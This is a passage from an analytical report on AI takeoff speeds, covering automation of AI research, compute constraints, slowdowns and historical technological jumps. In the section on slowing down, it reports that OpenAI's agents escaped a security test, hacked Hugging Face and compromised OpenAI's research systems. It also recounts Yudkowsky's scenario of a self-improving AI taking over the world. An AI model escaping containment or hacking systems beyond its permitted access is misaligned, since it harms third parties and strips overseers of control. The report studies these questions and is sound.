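| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

These results imply that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between what AI produces and the human effort needed at the next stage is about 0.25. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

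If σ were 0.25 in AI research, the ceiling with 80% of tasks automated would be about 8.5 times instead of 62 times. But Tadepalli's condition on tasks would still hold under his central estimates, because f rises quickly. The work left to people could severely slow research for a while without preventing a later explosion.

AI research also differs from publishing software because an AI company can put a useful improvement straight into its next training run. A software developer may have no reason to release new versions more often, and a good app can fail because nobody hears of it. AI companies may therefore keep more of the gain from faster coding, though their researchers still have to find out which improvements are useful.

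### The cost of AI labour

AI labour is still far from free. At the company studied by He and colleagues, spending on the coding agent Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Code changes per developer rose only about 1.7-fold over the same period, so spending per change increased more than tenfold.

Use at AI companies is much heavier. In mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000. At $7,000 a day, a researcher would use $1.75 million of AI over 250 working days. OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers do to run the same models, but the chips its researchers use could otherwise serve customers or run experiments.

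Costs have risen even though a given level of performance has become much cheaper, because researchers use stronger models, give them longer tasks and run several at once. Falling prices therefore don't automatically give a company a thousand AI workers for every person. If the AI systems most useful for research are always the expensive ones, a company could have high f and remain in the upper rows of Tadepalli's table for some time.

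### AI researchers that learn slowly

AI could be cheap to run and need no help from people but still make slow progress if it takes a long time to learn. Vladimir Nesov makes this argument in reply to Greenblatt's case for a large one-time speed-up.

Current models can reason perhaps 200 times as fast as a person. But in Nesov's view they gain deep new skills only when a developer trains the next model, largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Notes and past conversations help a model use the skills it has, but they are a weak substitute for training. When a problem requires a skill the model lacks, it can build suitable practice problems and train a successor, but it has to wait for that training to finish.

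Suppose a research problem requires ten new ideas, and nobody can properly understand one until they have mastered the one before. A person who needs two months for each idea would finish in 20 months. An AI system that masters one idea with each new model, and gets a new model every four months, would take 40 months. Making the system think 200 times as fast would hardly help, because almost all of the 40 months is spent on training.

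The same system could be extremely fast at research that uses only skills it already has. Nesov expects it to find many of the easier improvements that growing compute makes possible, and then slow down when compute growth slows. A takeoff could still begin whenever a person or an AI system found a way for AI to learn quickly. Nesov gives a 50% chance that this happens by 2032 or 2033.

Greenblatt replied that this sounds like AI automating perhaps 98% of AI research, everything except the discovery of new methods. He also thinks the limits of present methods are very high, so an AI system that reached them could probably work out how to go further. To automate everything within the present approach, he argues, AI would already have to be reasonably good at making significant advances in general.

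Nesov insists that AI does all the research in this scenario, including the search for new methods, but it is slower than people on some problems.

The slow-learning case is full automation only if companies stop using people for work that people do faster, perhaps because AI is much cheaper. The degree of automation depends on who does the work, so if AI does all of it, f is 100% even if a project takes 40 months instead of 20. But if people are faster at some of the most valuable problems, a company in a hurry has a strong reason to keep paying them to work on those problems, which would keep f below 100%. Greenblatt's 98% therefore seems more likely than full automation.

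The disagreement about the label doesn't settle how fast progress would be. With 98% of tasks automated, Tadepalli's formula puts the maximum speedup at 50 times or more. That figure assumes that people can move all their effort to the remaining 2% and get through it fifty times as fast. If the remaining work consists of mastering one difficult idea after another, adding people won't speed it up nearly that much, and that 2% could determine the pace of all the research.

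The weak point in Nesov's argument is the claim that present models can't make up for slow learning in other ways. The Claude agents that worked on Anthropic's supervision problem made a lot of progress without waiting for a new model. But they had a clear score to improve, so their progress is only modest evidence about research that requires new concepts.

The limitation may also be temporary. In an interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Jakub Pachocki says that OpenAI is building continual learning, which lets a model keep acquiring skills while it is in use, and calls it "the key." His remark supports Nesov's view that learning matters a great deal, but it also suggests that at least one company is trying hard to overcome the limitation.

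### Training time and limits on parallel work

Even an AI system that learns well from experience may have to wait for its successors to be trained. If each training run takes three months and each generation depends on the last, a company can complete at most four generations a year. It can train several models at the same time, but a run that starts today can't use ideas that will only become possible once another of today's runs is finished.

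More efficient training can shorten the wait, but any gain used to save time can't also be used to increase the new model's effective compute. If training becomes four times as efficient, a company with the same chips could train an equally capable model in a quarter of the time, or train a model with twice the effective compute in half the time.

Chan and colleagues note that companies could also keep improving one model through post-training instead of training a new one from scratch. They say it is unclear how far either approach can go, and that there is no direct evidence of how much training time would limit progress. In a report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson describe training time as one of two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. They expect it to slow progress but think there are plausible ways around it.

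Training is one example of a wider problem, which is that some research steps have to happen in order. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make them, test them and probably repeat this several times.

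Standard models of research assume that extra researchers become less useful as their number grows, but set no limit on how much they can speed up progress. Under Davidson and Houlden's cautious assumption, each doubling of research labour makes progress 1.2 times as fast, so a million times as many researchers would still make it 38 times as fast. Trammell thinks there is a maximum amount of research labour that people or AI systems can usefully divide up, coordinate and recombine at any given time. Beyond that maximum, more researchers add nothing until someone finds better ways to organise the work.

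What happens after full automation then depends on how fast this maximum rises:

| Growth in the amount of research that can usefully run in parallel | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research labour | The limit makes no difference. |
| Slower than research labour, but faster than technology in general | An explosion still happens, but more slowly. |
| Only fast enough for steady exponential growth | Progress may become faster, but it does not keep accelerating. |

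In the last row, AI does all the research and the result is a one-time speed-up.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know and can share code and experiment logs without any training. Trammell therefore expects that switching from people to AI could bring a large one-time increase in the maximum. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. A workforce of millions of AI researchers, like the one Chan and colleagues describe, could duplicate a lot of work.

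Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, and that limits on parallel work have rarely been the main constraint. That history may be a poor guide, because research labour has never grown as fast as it would after automation. Researchers could test the idea by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time, and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping. Until someone does this carefully, the maximum could be anything from a serious obstacle to irrelevant.

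### Slowing down on purpose

A company may also be able to go faster and choose not to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research systems. On July 20 it temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Other research continued, and some of the paused work resumed under stricter controls.

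This sharply reduced the compute used for reinforcement learning. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the work on Astra, OpenAI's strongest class of models, was done to test the new safety and security measures.

The next restriction had a very different effect. On August 7, OpenAI moved Astra into more secure research systems because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Astra's compute use fell, but other models took up about 85% of the decline. OpenAI's figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in the work OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

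Chips moved to other models may be less useful than before. If Astra was the best model to study, the restriction may have slowed OpenAI's progress by more than 2%. But in August, the number of experiments per researcher was still the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that these figures come from a company that wanted its restriction to work. An unwilling company might find even more ways to continue its research.

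Anthropic's delay was longer and came before training began. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

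The delay may postpone the arrival of dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. Anthropic could continue smaller experiments in the meantime and use what it learns in the next run, while its competitors carry on as before.

A much slower takeoff would probably require a longer slowdown involving more companies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risks very small would take many years, and that the United States would likely need an agreement with China because the US lead is much shorter than that. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. They disagree about what people should do, but AI could still do most of the remaining research under either kind of slowdown.

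Governments could also try to slow one part of the feedback loop. Tadepalli suggests limiting progress in efficiency, since in his model an explosion can't happen if efficiency improves too slowly, however many tasks AI can do. On his central estimate, reducing the returns to efficiency research by about 6% would be enough. But his 95% range for those returns runs from 0.45 to 2.5, so the reduction needed could be anywhere from zero to about 60%.

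## Fast progress from a new method found by people

AI capabilities could also jump while people are still doing most of the research, if somebody finds a much better way to build AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) lists such a new paradigm as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning a system more capable than large organisations of people. The other three are scaling up existing methods, combining large numbers of AI systems, and having AI improve itself.

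### The brain in a box

The oldest version of this idea is Yudkowsky's. *Tracing the steps* links the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to a scenario he described in 2011, in which an AI starts very small, rewrites its own source code and outcompetes the rest of the world. According to Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky for years, the claim is that a cheap, unnoticed AI that is not very capable at first could become powerful enough to take over the world in about a weekend.

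In this scenario, a small team writes a program that is just good enough at improving itself to do the rest of the work without them. Within about two days, AI goes from doing almost none of the world's AI research to doing all the research that matters.

Yudkowsky expects such speed because some processes are much better than others at finding good designs. Natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. So a better designer can matter far more than extra time or resources. An AI that could change its own architecture would be improving its ability to design, as well as its designs.

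Hanson replies that the growth of the world's overall capacities has sped up greatly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Dozens of other new factors over the same few million years had no such effect. The gains from the three events were also shared more equally each time, so a basement project that left everyone else behind would break the pattern. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and Yudkowsky at over 10%. Three events are weak evidence, as Hanson himself says.

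The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about hand-coded AI, but the field developed differently. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the view he defended in the debate implied. The leading companies now train models in enormous data centres, and their competitors have been able to see their methods improve for years.

### Byrnes's argument

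In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defended a version of the scenario that depends less on self-improvement. He expects a small group to develop a new kind of AI that learns much like the human brain, and he thinks takeoff would be very fast even if people did all the research. His argument has three main premises.

The first is that current methods are not the final ones. Byrnes believes that large language models will never reach superintelligence, however much developers scale them up or add to their training. In his view, they get most of their abilities by imitating human writing, which brings rapid progress at first but makes it hard to go beyond what people already know. He pointed out in 2025 that no AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, although groups of people can.

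Byrnes states this belief without arguing for it at length, and it looks weaker now than it did then. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, made with AI, is hard to reconcile with a ceiling near existing human knowledge. Mathematics may be a favourable case, since a computer can check a proof, whereas the only way to check a business plan is to try it. But a fast takeoff of this kind could happen even if language models don't fail. It requires only that a much better method exists and that people find it before language models have transformed AI research.

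Byrnes's second premise is that the missing idea is fairly simple. His evidence is the cortex, the outer part of the brain, which he regards as more or less a single learning algorithm. It has about 100 million similar, repeating units. The instructions for growing it must fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also describes the rest of the body. Human brains have evolved only a little since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, yet the same design let people invent farming, science and rockets.

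Critics dispute this premise for several reasons. Some think the cortex does roughly what language models already do, building a large predictive model of the world, and that the important differences lie in other parts of the brain. In that case, the next advance might add to language models instead of replacing them. Others point out that several designs quite different from the Transformer perform about as well but not much better, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. Neuroscientists have also been trying to explain the cortex for decades, and they have dozens of theories about what its layers do but no simulation with any practical use.

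Byrnes replies that a simple idea can still take a long time to find. His examples are wheeled suitcases, which people took surprisingly long to invent, and the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize, although the proof might be elegant. This is a fair reply to the critics, but the second example now creates a different problem for his argument, because if finding the missing idea is like proving the Riemann hypothesis, AI may well play a large part in finding it.

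The third premise is that very little work separates a promising first version from superintelligence. Byrnes roughly guesses that it would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, starting when the new method first does something clearly relevant to human-level AI. By contrast, he reads *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of an AI takeoff, as requiring millions of person-years for the same progress.

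This difference determines whether a fast takeoff needs automated research. Thirty researchers could do 30 person-years of work in one year. Ten thousand researchers would take a century to do a million person-years, so only an enormous AI workforce could do it quickly. Byrnes explains the contrast with a formula from Bostrom:

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort applied / difficulty of further improvement

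In most accounts of a fast takeoff, improvement keeps getting harder, but AI increases research effort even faster. Byrnes expects research effort to stay about the same while the difficulty falls sharply, because researchers will have switched to a new method, most of whose easy improvements haven't been made yet.

Byrnes explains why so little work would remain by comparing the new kind of AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It is hard to build such a program that plays as well as a skilled human, but it then needs little more than extra training to play far better than any human. Language models start by learning from human writing, whereas an AI that learns from scratch would have to develop most of its abilities before it became useful. Its developers could then make it larger and faster, or run many copies that share what they learn.

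He concludes that the new method would go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most. A single training run might pass both thresholds in the same week. He is much less sure when this would begin, and in 2025 he guessed it was 5 to 25 years away.

Most of the predicted speed depends on the third premise, which has the least evidence. The figure of 30 person-years is a guess about an algorithm that nobody has seen. AlphaZero also had unusually favourable conditions, since board games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play them millions of times. An AI learning to run a company or a laboratory would get slower and less reliable feedback.

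### How often technology jumps

One way to judge these arguments is by how often other technologies have made sudden jumps in progress. Grace (2020) reports that the research group AI Impacts searched 37 technological trends and found ten events that each produced more progress on some measure than another century of the old trend would have. Five more events each produced between ten and a hundred years' worth of progress at the old rate. A further 48 departed from the trend by at least ten years, but the trends were too unclear for these to be strong evidence.

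Some of the largest jumps were these:

| Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | More than a week to send a message by ship | 16 hours for 98 words |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | The speed of the fastest ocean liner | About four times as fast |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosives up to about twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight | About 4,500 times as powerful |
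| A new superconductor, 1987 | Superconductivity up to about 30 degrees above absolute zero | Over 90 degrees |

Large jumps are probably rarer than ten in 37 trends would suggest. Grace's team was looking for jumps, so it probably examined more promising cases than a random sample would contain, and many of the trends lasted for centuries. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that the default chance of a large jump is quite low. It also reviews arguments that AI is different from other technologies and finds them unconvincing, though "not decisively so".

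A large jump on one measure can also matter little. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it apparently never filled its holds and lost money for years. It was about 400 years ahead of the previous trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth rate was already rising, as the data suggest.

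Some of the jumps in Grace's list fit Byrnes's story better than others. Nuclear weapons show that a new principle can improve on the old ones a thousandfold. But developing them took one of the largest research projects in history, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, so they are a poor precedent for a small group making a similar jump.

Superconductors are a closer match. Physicists had thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found it in an unexpected kind of ceramic, at a temperature only about as high as the old record. Related materials reached over 90 kelvin the next year and about 125 by 1988, with people doing all the research.

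Transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can look sudden. Aeroplanes improved steadily for 16 years, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then they were much faster than ships. A new kind of AI might likewise improve for years on toy problems and overtake language models as soon as it could handle language and research. Grace notes that people who watched the trends could have predicted a similar jump in the record when rockets became able to cross the ocean. Byrnes expects few people to be watching the new AI method, because he thinks it will look like a minor academic subfield until almost the end.

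The closest precedent within AI is AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the boom in deep learning in 2012. A small team built it, and it changed the direction of the field. But Grace found that it was only a few years ahead of the previous trend, which covered a very short period.

### Weak first versions and the need for compute

Christiano gives a reason to expect new methods in AI to follow this gentler pattern. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his view that "merely very powerful" AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years. He has made a similar point about the Wright brothers, whose first aeroplane needed much improvement before it mattered, and by then aviation was becoming an industry. A new kind of AI starting to do valuable work would attract money and researchers in the same way, so its inventors would be unlikely to stay far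 ahead.

Language models fit this description. Researchers at Google published the Transformer in 2017, and GPT-4 followed six years later, after much more work at several companies. The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM also grew with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found, so its first small versions showed only part of what it could do.

Byrnes replies that he can't think of anything that would let the new method do impressive things but still leave it short of superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work. Progress in language models had to wait for companies to build huge data centres and train thousands of specialists, but those data centres and specialists now exist. Progress could still be slow if the new method's best improvements appear only at large scale, because its developers would have to wait for big experiments, as today's companies do.

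Whether compute would hold them back depends on how much the new method needs. Byrnes thinks one gaming chip might be enough, and that training would take about a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. A rough estimate of the computation a human brain does while growing up is 15 times his figure, but still less than 2% of GPT-4's training. In 2025 that much computation cost around $200,000. Research would cost more than the final training run. OpenAI's final runs took only about a tenth of its research compute in 2024, and at the same ratio the whole project would need about $2 million of compute, which a small company could afford.

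This scenario assumes that people can write a program that learns as efficiently as a brain and runs well on ordinary chips. Memory could be an obstacle, because a brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would take roughly 3,000 times the memory of a large gaming card. But nobody knows whether an AI would need that many connections.

If the method needed far more compute, a small group could not scale it up on its own hardware, but AI capabilities could still jump suddenly. The largest companies already own enough chips to scale up a promising method quickly, which is known as a hardware overhang. Their researchers could produce a fast takeoff without much help from AI, though the method's inventors might have to join one of those companies first.

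### The acceleration of 2024

Nobody has observed a takeoff of this kind, but AI progress has sped up at least once after people introduced a new method. The best score on the capabilities index rose by about 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15.5 afterwards. Epoch AI notes that the speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which companies train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

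OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the full o1 in December. The best score rose from about 132 in May to 142 in December. At the old pace, that ten-point rise would have taken about 14 months instead of seven.

AI did very little of the research behind this. Even at the start of 2025, Claude was writing only a few percent of Anthropic's merged code. The episode is a fairly clear example of faster progress with a low degree of automation. But it was far from a takeoff, since the pace less than doubled and these data show no sign of the runaway growth that Yudkowsky and Byrnes describe.

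The new method also spread quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, that scored higher than o1-preview had four months earlier. This is closer to what Christiano would expect than to a scenario in which one small project leaves everyone else behind.

Epoch AI's estimate is imprecise. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to just 17 record-setting models, and the 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. Two lines usually did better than one on resampled data, but Epoch AI did not test whether a smoothly accelerating curve would do better still.

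The timing also doesn't quite fit. The change of pace most likely came in April 2024, and even the end of its 90% interval, in mid-August, is before the release of o1-preview. The fitting method may partly explain this, because the two lines have to meet, so a sudden rise in scores in September would tend to move the bend earlier. Companies were also spending more on reinforcement learning and letting models think for longer, so increased compute probably explains some of the faster progress.

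### Claude Mythos Preview

The second episode is the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which made Anthropic's trend between 1.86 and 4.28 times as steep, depending on where the new trend begins. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the gains the company could identify to human research. The people involved confirmed in interviews with Anthropic that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time.

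Anthropic says this is its most direct evidence and also the hardest to support in public, because the research is commercially sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information. The company also had a reason to prefer the explanation that people caused the speed-up. Under its safety policy, doubling the pace of progress crosses an important threshold if AI causes it, but not if people do.

Still, Anthropic had some reason to doubt claims about AI's contribution. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, several staff credited it with major discoveries. Anthropic looked into these claims and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

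Even if people had all the important ideas, the degree of automation may not have been low. AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code by early 2026, although it led only 1% of research and development work in March. The researchers may have meant that no model suggested the key advance, in which case AI could still have done much of the work needed to test it. The 2024 episode is therefore a clearer example.

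The jump was also small by Grace's standards. Anthropic later calculated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year. The model was therefore about five months ahead of that trend, while Grace's smallest category starts at ten years.

There are several reasons to doubt that this was a lasting change of pace due to a new method:

- The earlier trend rests on only eight models, and the new one on even fewer.
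- Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well, so its score has a wide margin of error. Anthropic also found that the result depends on which benchmarks it includes.
- Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models larger than Opus, Anthropic's previous top class. If so, some of the gain came from extra compute.
- Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only one point above the old trend, or about a month ahead of it.

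The result for Opus 4.7 is the most informative of these. If Anthropic's researchers had found a generally better way to train models, it would probably have helped Opus too, unless they found it too late to use. A larger model would explain both results more simply. Anthropic's progress did speed up later in 2026, but that may have had separate causes, so we can't infer from it what happened in April.

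### When the new system can do research

In both episodes, the new models were too weak to take over AI research. A superintelligent system could take it over immediately, so the degree of automation would be low before the jump and close to 100% by the end.

The two versions of the scenario differ in how much of the speed this explains. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI's work on itself turns a weak program into a powerful one over a weekend. The takeoff would not be fast without this automated research, even though almost no research was automated beforehand.

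In Byrnes's version, people could do all the research themselves. Suppose 15 researchers need two years, or 30 person-years, to get from a promising first version to superintelligence. After 18 months, their AI becomes good enough to take over the research, and it does the last six months of work in one month. AI has then done a quarter of the work and shortened the takeoff from 24 months to 19, or by about a fifth. If Byrnes is right about how little work is needed, this is a fast takeoff that automation didn't cause.

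A company or government that tracked only the degree of automation would have no warning of this kind of fast progress. For the first 18 months AI would do none of the project's research, and for much of that time the new system might look less useful than an ordinary language model.

But a jump that begins with little automation is becoming less likely as AI does more of the research. Byrnes expects language models to remain useful tools, like programming software. That became harder to believe after August 2026, when Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work. If a new method arrives in the 2030s, as his timeline allows, AI may already be doing most AI research. High automation and rapid progress would then occur together, even if a few dozen people with the same idea could have progressed nearly as fast.

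## Fast progress from a sudden increase in computing power

People could also speed up AI progress without a new method, by applying far more compute to the methods they already have.

Even if AI does none of the research, a company can use extra compute to do bigger training runs, run more experiments, or run more copies of a finished model and let each one think for longer. More copies can do more work even if no single copy is smarter, so a capabilities index might not show the change. The degree of automation rises only if the company uses those copies for AI research.

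A company's usable compute could jump by three routes:

- Companies exploit a hardware overhang by moving existing chips to a method that can suddenly make good use of them.
- Companies build new data centres much faster than before.
- A pause ends, and companies start the large training runs they had been holding back.

### How much compute a fast takeoff would need

Suppose half of each year's progress comes from compute, which grows fourfold a year, and half from software. Fourfold growth is realistic for a leading company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

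Each fourfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of progress, however many chips it takes. If compute grows by a factor of G in a year and software improves as usual, then

years of progress = ½ × (log G / log 4) + ½.

A tenfold increase in compute equals about 1.66 fourfold increases, so that year produces only 1.33 years of progress. For progress to go three times as fast, compute has to contribute 2.5 years of progress instead of half a year. That takes five fourfold increases in one year, or about 1,000 times as much compute.

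However, more compute also means more experiments, which should speed up software progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, consider the extreme case in which experiments are the only input to software research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of software and E is compute for experiments. A higher β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster, and a higher λ means that extra experiments help more. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Faster growth in compute then speeds up growth in software efficiency in the same proportion.

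If people's work matters as well, the effect is somewhere in between:

| Share of software progress that comes from growth in experiment compute | Pace if compute grows tenfold a year | Growth in compute needed to triple the pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 times | 1,000 times a year |
| Half | 1.5 times | 160 times a year |
| All | 1.7 times | 64 times a year |

The last two rows show where the pace settles if the growth continues. The effect within a single year is smaller, because most of the new chips arrive too late to contribute much. Even if doubling the compute for experiments immediately doubles the pace of software research, a steady tenfold rise over one year produces only 1.5 years of progress in that year. Under the same assumption, tripling the pace takes roughly 120 times the compute.

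Accounting for the objection reduces the compute needed for a tripling by a factor of about eight, but the amount is still enormous.

### Chips that already exist

In January 2026, the world had AI compute equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Most of this compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, so a few companies could redirect a large part of it.

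The world's stock of AI chips was about nine times OpenAI's. If OpenAI used half of its compute for research, and a tenth of that for final training runs, those runs used about 5% of its chips. A run using today's methods on every AI chip in the world could therefore be about 180 times as large. By the formula above, that increase equals a little under two years of progress.

Two years of progress within a few months would be very fast, but it would happen only once. It would also require stopping every AI product and experiment in the world to free up computing power.

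A hardware overhang matters much more if somebody finds a method that uses chips better. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* explains that developers could then cheaply copy the first human-level AI, run it very fast or quickly scale it up. If each copy needed one H100, which is more than Byrnes expects, the world's existing chips could run 15 million copies.

Compute alone could also cause a jump if capabilities suddenly started to rise more steeply with compute. An AI with slightly too little compute to reach that point would have to be much less capable than one with slightly more. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats this as an open question whose answer may depend on the type of AI.

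The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is probably the closest thing to a real example. Companies could scale up reinforcement learning quickly because it had used only a small part of their training compute. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that companies gained about two extra years of ordinary progress in 2024 and 2025 without increasing their compute spending any faster than before. The new method made existing chips more valuable, so the example doesn't show what more compute would have done by itself.

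### New data centres

Building more compute is much slower than redirecting it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives rough estimates of how long a company has to wait:

| What the company needs | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
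| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. Investors also prefer to see what each stage of spending earns before funding the next, so longer waits delay their next decision too. On the earlier trend, a company would have had a trillion-dollar cluster by around 2030, but Epoch AI expected these delays to push that back to around 2035.

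The waits can be shorter. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although such projects usually take one to two years. Chip production can also rise suddenly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of the Google AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. That is more than OpenAI's total computing power at the end of 2025. But the number of chips shipped rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the gain came from a switch to more powerful chips.

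World production as a whole isn't accelerating like this. The amount of new AI compute doubles every nine months, which means it grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Emberson earlier estimated a factor of 3.3 a year in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. Growth may have slowed, though some of the difference could come from changes in the data.

The amounts in the earlier table look even less plausible in chips and electricity. If OpenAI had expanded from its position at the end of 2025, with equally efficient chips, it would have needed the following:

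| Growth in one year | H100 equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 7 million | 8 gigawatts |
| 10 times | 17 million | 19 gigawatts |
| 64 times | 109 million | 122 gigawatts |
| 1,000 times | 1.7 billion | 1,900 gigawatts |

A tenfold expansion would have taken more chips than the world had. A thousandfold expansion would use about half the electricity the world is likely to consume in 2030. Better chips would reduce the power needed, but nowhere near enough to make an expansion that large possible in a year.

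Actual plans are much smaller. In its annual outlook, published in November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, counts 93 large AI facilities with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts and expects $4 trillion of spending, according to Morales's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). Under governments' stated policies, all the world's data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

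Some of these facilities may never open. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) reports that in some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would need more electricity than everyone there now uses at peak times. Connecting to the grid is also a problem in many places, and IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects stuck in connection queues, including wind and solar farms as well as data centres.

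Companies can avoid the queue by generating their own power, but they still have to wait for equipment. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the agency's work, reports waits of about five years for gas turbines, two to three years for transformers and one to two years for high-end memory. Companies have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power for data centres but are building only 5.6. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*), so extra power alone wouldn't allow a sudden expansion.

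Money is another limit. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected them to invest 75% more in 2026. They can't fund this much themselves, so how fast they build now depends on how much investors think AI will earn. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025. Sixty-four times as much would cost around $1 trillion, and a thousand times as much would cost $15 trillion, almost four times what the IEA expects to be spent on all data centres.

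Compute is therefore more likely to slow AI progress in the next few years than to cause a sudden surge. Whitfill and colleagues estimate the effect of slower compute growth. In their model, if research compute grows half as fast, so do time horizons. Under OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI reaches a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is seven years if AI has to succeed 80% of the time.

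These delays depend on the assumption that experiments are the only input to software research. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, but so did spending on researchers, so we can't tell from the trends which input mattered. Whitfill and colleagues found that time horizons rise fairly regularly with training compute within two families of models, which supports the part of the model about training but not the part about research. Time horizons also began to grow faster in 2024 when compute did not, which is evidence against strict proportionality. And the model assumes there is no software intelligence explosion, so it can't be used to judge whether automated research would make up for slower growth in compute.

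### Do pauses build up an overhang?

Compute could also become available suddenly if companies paused large training runs and then resumed them. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to.

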